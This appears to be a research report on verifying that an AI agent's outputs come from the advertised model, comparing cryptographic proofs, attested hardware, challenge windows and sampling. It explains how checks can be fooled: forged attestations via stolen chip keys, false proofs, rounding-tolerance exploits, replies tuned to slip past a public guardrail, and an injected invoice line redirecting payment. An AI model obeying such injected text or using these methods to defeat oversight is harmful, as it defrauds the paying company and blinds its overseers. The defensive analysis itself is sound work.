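Xia and colleagues' survey describes proving as several orders of magnitude slower than the computation itself. Sanjaya and colleagues found that zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens that the same machine had generated in 94.55 milliseconds, about 1,560 times as long. Splitting the proof into linked parts and proving them in parallel made proving up to 6.84 times faster.

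The November systems have much smaller slowdowns. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve takes about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary inference, and about 94 times under the heaviest load tested. Sable's lower figure does not mean that it is faster, because Solberg compared Sable with its own serving program, while Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used one. Solberg estimates that FlashProve takes 6 to 11 times less time per active parameter and token than Sable on a mixture-of-experts model.

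The slowdown remains high partly because AI chips are very fast at low-precision arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic in a finite field. The prover also has to commit to or otherwise account for every intermediate number, and these greatly outnumber the weights. One pass of Qwen2.5-32B over 16,384 tokens produces about 600 billion numbers to commit to and 700 billion lookups. These don't fit in the machine's memory, so Sable processes the model one layer at a time.

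Some of the proving work doesn't grow with the length of the request. In the survey's measurements of fine-tuning, a form of further training, the work of opening the commitment to the fixed weights stayed nearly constant between 64 and 2,048 tokens. FlashProve's first commitment takes about 39 minutes but then covers roughly 16 million requests.

For the invoice, the price of a proof is no longer a serious obstacle. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, so proofs for 10,000 invoices of that length would cost $640. Each proof takes 92.5 seconds, a delay that a supplier can easily accept but that may be too long for a customer in a live chat.

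#### Checking and secrecy

Sable's proof for that request is 134.8 MiB, and one CPU core takes 19 seconds to check it. A FlashProve proof is about 18.8 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 CPU threads, or 21 seconds on one. A payment system could handle either, although 10,000 Sable proofs would need about 1.4 terabytes of storage.

The more important difference is that FlashProve's proof hides the weights, while each Sable proof reveals part of the committed data. Solberg calculates that a client could recover all the weights from about 19,000 Sable proofs. Sable in its present form is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

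### How a false proof can pass

#### Missing constraints

A proof establishes only that some equations hold, so the designer must make sure that only the intended computation can satisfy them. Models constantly divide and round. To prove that 20 ÷ 8 rounds down to 2, the prover supplies a quotient q and a remainder s, and the verifier checks that 20 = 8q + s. The correct values are q = 2 and s = 4.

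If the designer forgets to require that s is between 0 and 7, the prover can choose q = 0 and s = 20, or any other quotient with a matching remainder. Even with that requirement, a verifier that works modulo 97 would accept q = 14 and s = 5, because 8q + s is then 117, which equals 20 modulo 97. The designer also has to limit q to 11 or less, which keeps 8q + s below 97.

A second verifier that uses the same equations would accept the same false proof. Solberg therefore gives limits for every operation in Sable and proves that each one has exactly one permitted output. Lookups need a limit too, because if a false value occurs exactly p times, its terms in the LogUp equation add up to p/(Z − a), which is zero modulo p, and the equation doesn't detect it. Sable's 700 billion lookups far exceed its prime p of 2.1 billion, so Sable splits them into groups of at most 2³⁰, or about 1.1 billion.

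#### The wrong commitment

A valid proof can be for the wrong model. If the hosting firm supplies both the proof and the commitment, it can commit to a cheaper model and prove that this model produced the output. It could also substitute different lookup tables, which determine the functions inside the model. Solberg therefore requires the verifier to get the commitment and a hash of the tables from a source other than the server. Anyone can recompute both for an open model. For a closed model, the company checking the proof has to rely on whoever published the commitment and on evidence that it belongs to the advertised model.

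#### The 2025 attack on Fiat–Shamir

Security proofs for the Fiat–Shamir method usually treat the hash as a perfectly random function. Real hash functions are short programs that other programs can run. Researchers had long known that this could make the method unsound, but their examples used protocols designed to fail.

*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) broke a standard protocol based on GKR. The attack uses a computation that includes the protocol's hash function. This lets the computation compute the challenge the verifier will use and set its values so that a false claim passes at that challenge. Changing the hash function doesn't help, because an attacker can build a matching computation for each one. The paper also showed how to rewrite any program so that its outputs stay the same but the verifier accepts a proof of a false output.

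The attack works only if the attacker can choose the program. A provider that has to use a published model architecture has much less freedom to do this, and the attack does not obviously apply to Sable or FlashProve. But Sable's stated soundness error assumes a perfectly random hash. A company should be wary of a provider that writes its own circuit, the set of equations that describes the model, even if the circuit gives the right answer on every test.

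#### Broken assumptions

Elliptic-curve commitments are binding only if the discrete logarithm problem is hard. A large enough quantum computer could solve it, and Wang notes that NanoZK is not secure against one. Someone who could break the commitment could open it to different weights and produce a proof that passes verification for almost any answer. Proofs made before the break would still be good evidence if the company could show when it received them.

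Hash-based systems such as Sable and FlashProve avoid this problem, and Xia and colleagues call such systems "plausibly post-quantum". They still depend on their hash functions, and an attacker who could find two inputs with the same hash could undermine their Merkle trees.

The cryptographic results that Anthropic published on 30 November 2026 concern another branch, lattice cryptography. The main one is a quantum algorithm for certain structured-lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the algorithm does not break the current US post-quantum standards. The algorithm gives no direct reason to doubt elliptic-curve or hash-based proofs, though designers of lattice-based proofs should examine it closely. The Record reported in December that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed separate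 discoveries about cryptography now in use. The details haven't been published, so outsiders can't tell whether these discoveries affect elliptic curves.

#### Mistakes in the software

FlashProve comes with Lean proofs that its protocol is sound, complete and zero-knowledge. It has two verifiers, a slow one in Lean and a fast one in C++ for everyday use, and they agreed on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand.

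The prover is not formally verified, so a fault in it could leak the provider's weights or leave the provider without a valid proof for an honest answer. Such a fault matters less for soundness, which must hold against any prover.

### The right model with the wrong answer

None of these systems tests whether the answer is correct, so the misread $48,000 invoice would come with a valid proof. Wang excludes attacks on the model itself, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead it.

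A proof also doesn't show that the prompt can be trusted. A fraudster could add a line to the invoice that tells the agent to use a new bank account, and the proof would then show that the right model followed the fraudster's instruction. The hosting firm could also add an instruction before the company's text. Solberg guards against this by giving the verifier the entire sequence of tokens, so that it can reject a proof about a longer prompt. Song's system makes the provider commit to its hidden prompts in advance, which keeps them secret but prevents the provider from changing them unnoticed for one customer.

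Agents also receive text from other programs. If the agent asks the warehouse system whether the goods arrived and gets a false reply, a proof of inference covers only what the model did with that reply. Song states that FlashProve-Next does not guarantee that such replies are true.

A payment system that already checks the amount, payee and delivery against its own records may gain little from a proof of which model handled each invoice. If a cheaper model proposes a payment that doesn't match the records, the check catches it. The proof is more useful when the company has no such check and relies on earlier tests of the model, because those tests are informative only if the same model is still in use. Safety evaluators who test a model also need to know that the provider is serving that same model to the public.

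## Relying on attested hardware

The hosting firm can avoid most of the computation that a proof requires by running the model on attested hardware, in an isolated area of the processor called a trusted execution environment. The model can keep its ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and the company checks a few signatures and hashes instead of a large proof. But the company has to trust the chip's maker and anyone who can open the server.

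### How a verifier comes to accept an output

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, set out the usual procedure. With a safeguard against replayed statements added, it would work like this for the invoice:

1. The company settles on an approved build, which is one exact version of the program that runs the model, and computes its hash.
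2. The hosting firm loads the program into the isolated area. The chip hashes the program as it loads, and this hash is the measurement.
3. The company sends the invoice with a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The program proposes a payment. It hashes the invoice, the nonce and the payment together, and the chip signs a statement that contains this hash and the measurement.
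5. The company checks the signature and the chain of certificates behind it, which must end at the manufacturer's root key.
6. The company compares the measurement with the hash of the approved build.
7. The company hashes its own copies of the invoice and nonce with the payment it received, and checks that the result matches the hash in the statement.

If the firm loads a different program, the measurement won't match. The nonce prevents the firm from reusing an old statement, and the last step prevents it from attaching a genuine statement to a different payment. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tried all three attacks on an emulated security chip, and the checks caught each one. This shows that the protocol works as designed, but it isn't evidence about any real chip.

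The chip can sign one statement instead of a new one for every payment. The program creates a signing key inside the isolated area and includes the public half in that statement, and it can then sign each payment with the key. Marlin, a company that offers attested machines for AI agents, describes registering such a key on a blockchain so that other programs can recognise the agent.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the measurement describes the program at launch. It therefore stays the same even if a malformed invoice later exploits a bug. The measurement also identifies the model only if the chip measures the weights, and Sokolov notes that this isn't the case in every deployment.

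Attestation works even when the model picks its words at random, because the program commits to whatever output it produced. But an outsider can't confirm the output by rerunning the model unless the record also specifies the random numbers and the exact order of the arithmetic.

### Graphics processors

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which need their own attestation. NVIDIA introduced one with the generation that includes the H100. Much of the design is secret, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced it together from patents, open-source drivers and experiments.

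NVIDIA burns a unique key into each GPU during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it combines a built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs its reports. A verifier checks a chain of five certificates and confirms with an NVIDIA server that none has been revoked. It then compares the measurements in the GPU's report with reference values that NVIDIA publishes.

The GPU's protection depends on a protected virtual machine on the main processor, which holds the weights and the prompt before passing them to the GPU. Anyone who breaks into that virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection. The company therefore needs statements from both chips and some assurance that they are in the same computer.

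Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confidential LLM Inference* that the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory and that the direct links between H100s are unprotected. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, addresses both gaps.

### How much attested hardware slows a model down

Chrapek and colleagues measured the slowdown on Intel processors and on a single H100. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested two models on an H100 in Google's cloud. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) used a server with eight Blackwell B200s.

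| Study | Hardware | Loss of throughput |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel server processors | under 10% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 15% and 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, well configured | about 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, standard software | 30–40% |

Wang and colleagues report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide by the slower, protected speed. The table shows the drops relative to the unprotected speed. Users also waited 21.8% and 27.8% longer for the first token.

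The results vary so much because the protection slows communication with the GPU but hardly affects the GPU's own calculations. Asad and Grunseid found that each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per token step, protection made each step 2.41 times as long. When they bundled the commands into one, protection made the step only 1.04 times as long. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the slowdown on an H200 also shrinks as requests get longer and the server handles more of them together.

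Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they didn't measure how long attestation itself takes. Still, even the worst overhead in the table is small compared with that of proving, since Sable takes at least 41 times as long as running its model without a proof.

### What the company has to trust

The trusted base for an attested payment includes all of the following:

- The manufacturer's keys must stay secret, and the manufacturer must certify only genuine chips. Anyone with a certified signing key can sign a statement about a program that never ran.
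- The chip's design must keep the host out of the isolated area. In April 2026, Intel responded to research on a technique called TDXRay, which lets a malicious cloud host infer data from memory-access patterns. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) advises programmers to prevent this in the software they run inside the protected area.
- The firmware must work correctly, and outsiders can inspect little of it. Gu and colleagues found that some control data between the processor and the GPU was unencrypted, so a hostile host might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.
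- Nobody may tamper with the machine physically.
- The approved build must do what the company thinks it does.

The approved build is especially hard to check when the program is a trade secret. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that attestation alone can't convince a verifier that secret code has any particular property, because the verifier sees only a hash. When the code is public, the developer can use a reproducible build, which gives exactly the same file on every computer. Anyone can then compile the code and compare its hash with the attested one, without trusting the developer's copy.

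### Attacks on server memory

The processor encrypts protected data before sending it to the memory modules. In autumn 2025, researchers showed that a cheap device placed between the two could defeat this protection. One weakness they used is that the encryption is deterministic, meaning the same data always gives the same encrypted text, so repetitions reveal information.

| Attack | Products affected | Cost of equipment |
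| --- | --- | --- |
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4, an older type of memory | under €50 |
| WireTap | Intel servers with DDR4 | up to about $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD servers with the newer DDR5 | under $1,000 |

Keysight (2025) puts the cost of the two DDR4 attacks at $50 to $1,000, and the lower figure fits the price that KU Leuven, the university behind Battering RAM, gives for its device. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. An attacker needs physical access to the server and, as Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, control of its operating system.

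TEE.fail extracted a signing key from an Intel machine that Intel's own service rated as fully up to date. With that key, an attacker could sign false statements for any other computer. This also undermined NVIDIA's attestation without breaking the GPU. The attack passed off a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as coming from the attacker's machine, and ran the work with no protection.

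The makers don't plan to fix this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected, and repeats that physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of its protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also treats such attacks as out of scope and says AMD plans no mitigations. NVIDIA acknowledged the issue, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the memory encryption on existing chips with an update, so these servers will probably stay vulnerable as long as they're in use.

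### When the operator attests to its own honesty

The makers' position is reasonable if the person with access to the server has no motive to cheat. A hospital that rents a machine from a large cloud provider mainly wants protection from hackers and other customers, and it can rely on the provider to guard the building.

The invoice company is in a harder position if the hosting firm owns its servers. The firm would save money by swapping in a cheaper model, and its staff can open the machines at any time. Soundness has to hold against every possible prover, including one who can physically tamper with the hardware. When an operator's own software produces the records, Sokolov says, "the witness is also the suspect". Attested hardware is meant to solve this problem, but an operator who can extract the chip's key can sign its own attestations, so the company is again relying on the operator's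 word.

Some blockchain networks are even more exposed because they let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation, regardless of where the machine is. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator in BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions, could see other people's transactions and trade ahead of them undetected.

Flashbots, which runs products on attested hardware, examined a separate timing attack on Intel's chips in its *T-time attack analysis* (2025). The attack requires full control of the host, and Flashbots concluded that its products were safe because it trusts its cloud providers not to carry out such an attack. The products may well be safe, but customers then have to trust the cloud provider as well as Intel.

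A key stolen from one machine can sign for any other, so guarding the hosting firm's own server isn't enough. The company should accept statements only from chips it knows are in a secure data centre. Chuang and colleagues recommend this and say that several blockchain projects are already introducing this restriction, along with checks of a machine's location.

### An agent whose replies carry an attestation

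Jin and colleagues built their system for agents that strangers use over the internet. An agent's developer may claim to run a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's replies or actions, but users can't see whether it runs. In this system, a public wrapper program contains the guardrail and runs in an isolated area on Amazon's cloud. The developer loads a private agent into the wrapper, which every reply has to pass through. Users can refuse to act on any reply without a valid attestation.

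| Question | Can an outsider check? |
| --- | --- |
| Did the published guardrail run on this reply? | Yes, if Amazon's system measures programs correctly |
| Did anyone change the reply afterwards? | Yes |
| What instructions did the developer give the agent? | No, they stay private |
| Which model wrote the reply? | Only which outside service the program called |
| Is the reply safe or true? | No |

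In separate tests, the researchers changed the guardrail's code, the attestation and the reply, and verification correctly failed every time. Replies took 25–38% longer to generate than on an ordinary machine, and signing a statement added about a tenth of a second. The machine cost about 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as the ordinary one.

The guardrail is the weak point. In the tests, Llama Guard 3, a model that screens for harmful content, missed 46% of the unsafe messages. The messages it missed would have come with valid attestations. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can test misleading replies against it until one gets through. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the system as proof of safety.

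Attestation also cannot show that an agent's purpose was legitimate, as *AI Identity* (2026) notes. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) tries to narrow this gap for agents on scientific supercomputers with AEGIS, a system that attests whether the actions it observes stay within the limits of the agent's authorised job. This is closer to what the invoice company needs, but somebody still has to write those limits correctly.

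### Adding later checks

If the hardware might be compromised, the company can treat an attested result as provisional and check it again later. Chan, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, propose this for AI services on blockchains. (A rollup is a system that does work outside a blockchain and posts the results to it.)

The user gets an attested answer in about half a second. Other participants can then rerun the model and dispute the answer during a challenge window, and the system sometimes requires a cryptographic proof of a randomly chosen answer. An operator caught giving a wrong answer loses a deposit.

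This reduces the trust needed if the user waits until the window closes. A false result then survives only if the hardware fails and nobody catches the error. With only one of the two protections, a single failure would be enough. A user who acts on the provisional answer doesn't get this benefit. If the payment system sends the $4,800 immediately, a later challenge can lead to a penalty for the operator but may not recover the money.

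The challenges also bring back some problems that attestation avoided. A challenger has to get exactly the same output on a different machine, so the model's arithmetic must be reproducible. The challenger also needs the prompt, which users encrypt to keep it from the operator.

If nobody challenges an answer, only a random proof request can expose cheating. Suppose an operator with a stolen key could divert the $4,800 payment, and the chance of a proof request for that payment is 1%. The deposit would have to exceed 99 times the gain, or $475,200, to make cheating unprofitable. The actual chance is lower, because the proposal's 1% applies to a whole batch, from which the system picks one answer. With 100 answers in a batch, the deposit would have to be about $48 million.

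Chan and colleagues work for DGrid AI, which develops such services, and their performance figures come from simulations. They report an average delay of 0.8 seconds, which is hard to reconcile with their formula, since a 1% chance of a 1,200-second proof would add 12 seconds on average.

They suggest requiring proofs more often as the value at stake rises, up to a proof every time for a $1,000 trade. When they wrote, a proof for a large model took hours. Sable has since made proofs quick and cheap enough to use for invoices, so a company using an open model could wait for the proof before it pays.

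## Accepting unless someone challenges

The company could also rely on a challenge window alone, without proofs or special hardware. It pays if nobody disputes the hosting firm's result in time. If somebody does, a referee decides who is right. The referee may have far too little computing power to run the model, so the two sides first have to narrow their disagreement to something it can check.

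### Finding the disputed step

If the company sends the same job to several firms and takes a majority vote, it gets a wrong answer whenever most of them are dishonest. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum's *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation* (2011) describes an arrangement they call refereed delegation of computation, which needs only one honest firm. Their journal article, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), includes a version for ordinary Windows programs, which they tested on cloud servers.

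The method works because if two firms start from the same input and end with different outputs, there must be a step where they agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it.

Suppose an invoice has 16 lines of $300 each. An honest firm adds them up and gets $4,800, while a dishonest one counts line 11 twice and gets $5,100. Both commit to their running totals, and the referee asks for the total at the midpoint of the disputed range.

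| Disputed range | Midpoint | Honest firm's total | Dishonest firm's total | Next range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| lines 1–16 | after line 8 | $2,400 | $2,400 | lines 9–16 |
| lines 9–16 | after line 12 | $3,600 | $3,900 | lines 9–12 |
| lines 9–12 | after line 10 | $3,000 | $3,000 | lines 11–12 |
| lines 11–12 | after line 11 | $3,300 | $3,600 | line 11 |

The firms agree on $3,000 after line 10. The referee looks up line 11, adds $300 and rejects the second firm's answer.

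Lying about a midpoint doesn't help the dishonest firm. If its total matches the honest firm's, the dispute moves to the second half of the range, and if it doesn't, to the first half. Either way, the new range starts from a state both firms accept. A firm that stops answering loses when its time runs out.

A real program's state is its whole memory, so the parties send the root of a Merkle tree of that memory instead of its contents. At the end, they reveal only the pieces of memory that the disputed step uses.

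Narrowing a range of 2³² steps, or about 4.3 billion, to a single step takes 32 rounds of halving. If the parties send seven intermediate states per round instead of one, they cut the range to an eighth each time and need 11 rounds. A developer of AgentChain, a dispute system running on a test network, gives the same figure in a forum thread on *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard that includes a registry for validation results. Fewer rounds save time because both sides need a chance to reply in each one. At two hours per round, 32 rounds could take 64 hours and 11 could take 22.

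### From programs to models

In *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024), the referee is a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. Smart contracts can do very little computation. For example, multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices would have far exceeded Ethereum's limit for a single block.

The provider runs the model at full speed on normal hardware. Disputes use a second version of the same code, compiled for a simple virtual machine whose individual instructions the contract can execute. That machine can hold at most 4 GB, while the 7-billion-parameter model in the paper takes up about 26 GB. Conway and colleagues therefore search in two phases. The parties first use their normal hardware to find the disputed operation, such as one matrix product. They then translate only that operation into the virtual machine's instructions and search those for the disputed one.

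*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) extends this to training. The first phase finds the disputed training step, and the second finds the disputed operation within it. Saving the model's state after every step would take too much storage, so the firms save it at intervals and rerun only the disputed stretch. With 20 saved states at each level of the search, they rerun less than 6% of the training. The referee then needs about a hundredth of the computing power that running the model would take, and often less. For example, if the firms disagree about which operation comes next, the referee only has to check the model's published design.

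Verde guarantees nothing if every firm is dishonest. If the firms give different wrong answers, the referee rules out all but one and accepts the one left. If they all give the same wrong answer, there is no dispute and that answer is accepted. Even when the firms are honest, rerunning the model only repeats its mistakes.

When the Verde paper appeared, cryptographic proofs took at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. Arun and colleagues put the total for Verde at less than ten times, including the second firm's run. Sable's proofs, which need much less work than those earlier ones, have since narrowed Verde's advantage.

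### When honest runs disagree

The search works only if honest firms get exactly the same numbers. Graphics processors with different numbers of cores can add the same numbers in different orders, which can change the rounding in the last digits and therefore the hashes. The search would then lead to a step that both firms had performed honestly, and the referee would penalise the firm whose hardware rounded differently from the referee's.

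opML avoids this with fixed-point numbers, which can slightly reduce accuracy, and with software that imitates floating-point arithmetic identically on every machine. Verde comes with RepOps, a library that fixes the order of additions within each entry of a matrix product but still computes different entries in parallel. On an A100 GPU, RepOps made a 1-billion-parameter Llama model 58% slower, and on an older T4 it made the model 218% slower. An 8-billion-parameter model ran 98% slower on a larger A100. The version in the paper supports only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU.

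Another option is to require everyone to use the same type of GPU and the same software, but their results may still differ. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of two serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, on one type of GPU. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode gave identical scores for the next token in every comparison, but with Gemma 3 4B, both programs' modes produced mismatches in every kind of test.

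One of these tests compared generating a reply token by token with processing the finished reply in larger pieces. In one vLLM configuration, only 5 of 384 comparisons matched. This matters for disputes because a challenger would want to check a finished reply in one pass, which is faster than generating it again. The mismatches don't always change the chosen token, but they would change any hash of the model's internal state.

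Results from Vosti, a serving program built by Qin and colleagues, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Vosti comes with machine-checked proofs that scheduling and memory management don't affect the result, assuming the GPU compiler works correctly. It is slower than the normal modes of vLLM and SGLang, and its guarantee applies only to a fixed hardware and software setup. *LLM-42* (2026) instead lets the model generate text normally, replays recent tokens in fixed-size windows, and goes back if they don't match.

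If honest runs match exactly, the referee doesn't need the search. In *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026), a system for agents that trade or settle disputes, a committee reruns the whole request on attested hardware and compares the output byte for byte. The operator wins if at least two-thirds of the committee report a match. Otherwise, the operator loses its deposit, which blockchain developers call slashing.

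Alves and colleagues point out that one honest rerun is enough to detect fraud, but proving the fraud to the system requires a vote. A dishonest group with just over a third of the votes could also get an honest operator slashed. The design assumes that honest verifiers hold at least two-thirds of all deposited money, but a randomly chosen committee may have a larger dishonest share than the whole pool.

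### What a tolerance lets a cheater do

The parties can also agree in advance on how much honest results may differ. In *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025), the model's owner publishes a tolerance for each operation, and the search is for the first part of the model where results differ by more than that tolerance. The provider can use ordinary GPU code but must run it with certain settings, which slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by 0.3%.

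TAO uses two kinds of tolerance. One is a mathematical limit on the rounding error in a single operation, and the other comes from measurements on four types of GPU, with a threefold safety margin. For language models, the measured differences are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the mathematical limits.

A cheater can exploit the tolerance by making tiny changes to the numbers inside the model, each small enough to pass as rounding, that together favour a different next token. If the model gives "hold" and "pay" nearly equal probability, these changes may be enough to switch its output from one to the other.

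Yao and colleagues tried this attack on Qwen3-8B. It succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts under TAO's mathematical limits, depending on how unlikely the target token was, and in up to 12.6% under a stricter worst-case analysis, which produces looser limits. None of 1,250 attempts succeeded under the measured tolerances, so by the 3/n rule the true rate for attacks like these is probably below about 0.24%. These figures are for a single token, and a cheater would have more chances than that, because a long reply has many tokens and a fraudster can choose the invoice.

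The tighter check also requires more trust. A committee reruns the disputed operation and votes, so most of its members must be honest, rather than just one party. Yao and colleagues argue that targeted cheating is unprofitable because the attack costs far more than the provider's fee. That may be true for a provider that only wants to save on computing, but one that can redirect a $4,800 payment could gain much more than its fee.

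### The watcher's incentive problem

Conway and colleagues calculate that if each of ten watchers is honest with probability one half, independently of the others, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is honest. But an honest watcher who never reruns the model won't catch errors.

If nobody cheats, nobody has a financial reason to check. Suppose a rerun costs a watcher $1 and catching a fraud pays $100. The watcher breaks even on average if one result in 100 is fraudulent. If fraud is rarer than that, checking loses money, and watchers who care only about profit stop, which makes fraud safe again.

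Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, work out where this settles for one provider and one watcher. Let C be the cost of a check, R the reward for catching a fraud, and L the watcher's own loss if a fraud gets through. The watcher checks only if the fraud rate is above

C / (R + L)

In equilibrium, the provider cheats at this rate, which is 1% when C = 1, R = 100 and L = 0. The watcher checks U / (R + U) of the time, where U is the provider's gain from an undetected fraud.

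The reward usually comes from the provider's deposit, so a larger deposit seems like an obvious remedy. The table applies the formulas to the invoice, assuming that a check costs $1, the gain from fraud is $4,800, and the reward equals the whole deposit.

| Deposit | Results that are fraudulent | Results the watcher checks | Average loss per payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | 1% | 98% | $0.98 |
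| $4,800 | 0.02% | 50% | $0.50 |
| $48,000 | 0.002% | 9% | $0.09 |

Larger deposits reduce losses, but they also reduce checking, because there is less fraud to find. Real systems usually destroy part of a forfeited deposit. Otherwise a provider could challenge itself from a second account and get all its money back.

Adding watchers can make fraud more common. In an example by Mamageishvili and Felten with much larger sums, going from one watcher to twelve raises the fraud rate almost sixfold, because the watchers expect to share the reward. The chance that nobody checks stays at about 0.1%. The model assumes that everyone cares only about money, so a few conscientious watchers would improve these numbers. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion and finds that watchers with little or no deposit would almost never check.

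The formula suggests that the best watcher is someone who would lose money from the fraud. If the company does the checking and stands to lose $4,800, checking pays when at least about one result in 4,900 is fraudulent. Lowering the cost of a check from $1 to one cent would also reduce the equilibrium fraud rate, from 1% to 0.01%. *VeriLLM* (2025) reports a way to recheck a model's output for about 1% of the cost of producing it.

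#### Paying, testing and penalising watchers

The company could give a watcher a reason to check everything by planting errors in slightly more than 1% of the results and paying a $100 reward for each one found. For 10,000 invoices, that means just over 100 planted errors and just over $10,000 in rewards, or about $1 per invoice. The planted errors must look like real frauds, and the payment system must never act on them.

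The system could also select watchers at random to report their results, and pay them for correct reports. If a watcher has a 1% chance of having to report and earns a little over $100 for a correct report, the expected payment is just over the $1 price of a check, so the watcher again has a reason to check. Both schemes guarantee that the watcher's income doesn't depend on real fraud, though checking is no cheaper.

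Penalties seem to be a cheaper way to get watchers to check results. In opML's version, the provider first publishes only a hash of its result. Each watcher hashes the result together with its own address, and must respond if this new hash is below a threshold. A watcher who hasn't run the model can't tell whether to respond. If the chance of having to respond is p and the penalty for a mistake is G, checking is worthwhile when p × G is greater than the cost of the check. For a $1 check and a 1% chance, the penalty must exceed $100.

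This works only if watchers can't guess the result. A payment amount alone is easy to find from its hash, so the result should also include the model's full internal state.

Lee (2025), in *Looking for Attention*, proposes asking one randomly chosen watcher for the two hashes just below the Merkle root of the claimed result. In Lee's model, penalties under $1,000 and tests in fewer than 1% of rounds are enough to keep watchers checking and providers honest. But a lazy watcher could pass the test by copying the hashes from a diligent one, and would repeat that watcher's mistakes.

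Penalties also don't cover the cost of checking. Watchers who pass every test still spend $1 on each check, and would rather leave unless someone reimburses them.

#### How large the deposit must be

As with random proof requests, the deposit depends on the provider's possible gain and the chance of detection. If watchers catch 5% of frauds, a provider that saves $1 per job by running a cheaper model must face a penalty of more than $20. For a provider that can divert a $4,800 payment, the penalty must exceed $91,200, which is 19 times the gain.

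Challengers usually put up deposits too, and lose them if they dispute a correct result. *Fortytwo* (2025) describes this arrangement as effective in practice and cites a service based on opML that had processed millions of requests without a successful attack. This is weak evidence, because attacks that nobody noticed would not be counted, and many of those requests may not have been worth attacking.

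### Actions that can wait

A challenge window must be long enough for watchers to notice a result, rerun the model and submit an objection, even if someone tries to block them. *Fortytwo* and Chan and colleagues both give seven days as typical. AgentChain uses 24 hours, extended to 48 when the network is busy. A result can stay provisional for longer if dishonest challengers dispute it one after another, although they lose a deposit for each false dispute.

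| Action | Can it wait a week? | Effect of a successful challenge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paying an invoice due in 30 days | Yes | The company cancels the payment |
| Releasing money from escrow | Usually | The money stays in escrow |
| Deleting old records | Yes, if a backup outlasts the window | The company restores the records |
| Buying shares at today's price | No | The operator loses its deposit, but the trade stands |
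| Sending a message to a customer | No | The customer has already read it |

Alves and colleagues recommend their system for actions that can't be undone, including trades by bots that move real money. A challenge can prevent such an action only if the system delays it until the challenge window closes.

An agent can act many times before one of these windows closes. An agent that makes one decision every ten seconds makes 60,480 in a week. If each decision builds on the ones before it, a successful challenge to the first could undermine all the others.

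The size of the deposit needed also depends on how fast payments accumulate. A company that receives 1,000 invoices a day, each for $4,800, has $33.6 million in provisional payments at the end of a week. If it holds the payments, it has reason to freeze all of them after one successful challenge. If it pays immediately, a dishonest hosting firm could divert far more than a $91,200 deposit before anyone proves the first fraud.

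In 2024, Conway and colleagues argued that a challenge window might end before a large model's proof was ready. That no longer holds when a model that Sable supports handles an invoice, so waiting a week for challengers makes little sense in that case unless checking is very cheap. The challenge method remains more useful for training runs and for models that need ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

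## Checking a random sample

A challenge window depends on outsiders choosing to check. The company can instead audit a random sample of payments itself. If it fully audits one payment in twenty, it learns whether that payment is right but gets no direct evidence about the other nineteen. It can also check a small random part of the computation behind every payment, though this may miss errors.

### The chance of catching a cheater

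Suppose the company audits each payment with probability q, a share f of the hosting firm's payments is bad, and an audit exposes a bad payment with probability d. For a given payment to expose the firm, it has to be bad, the company has to pick it, and the audit has to work, so the chance is q × f × d. If payments are independent, the firm gets through n of them undetected with probability (1 − qfd)ⁿ. The company therefore catches it at least once with probability

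1 − (1 − qfd)ⁿ

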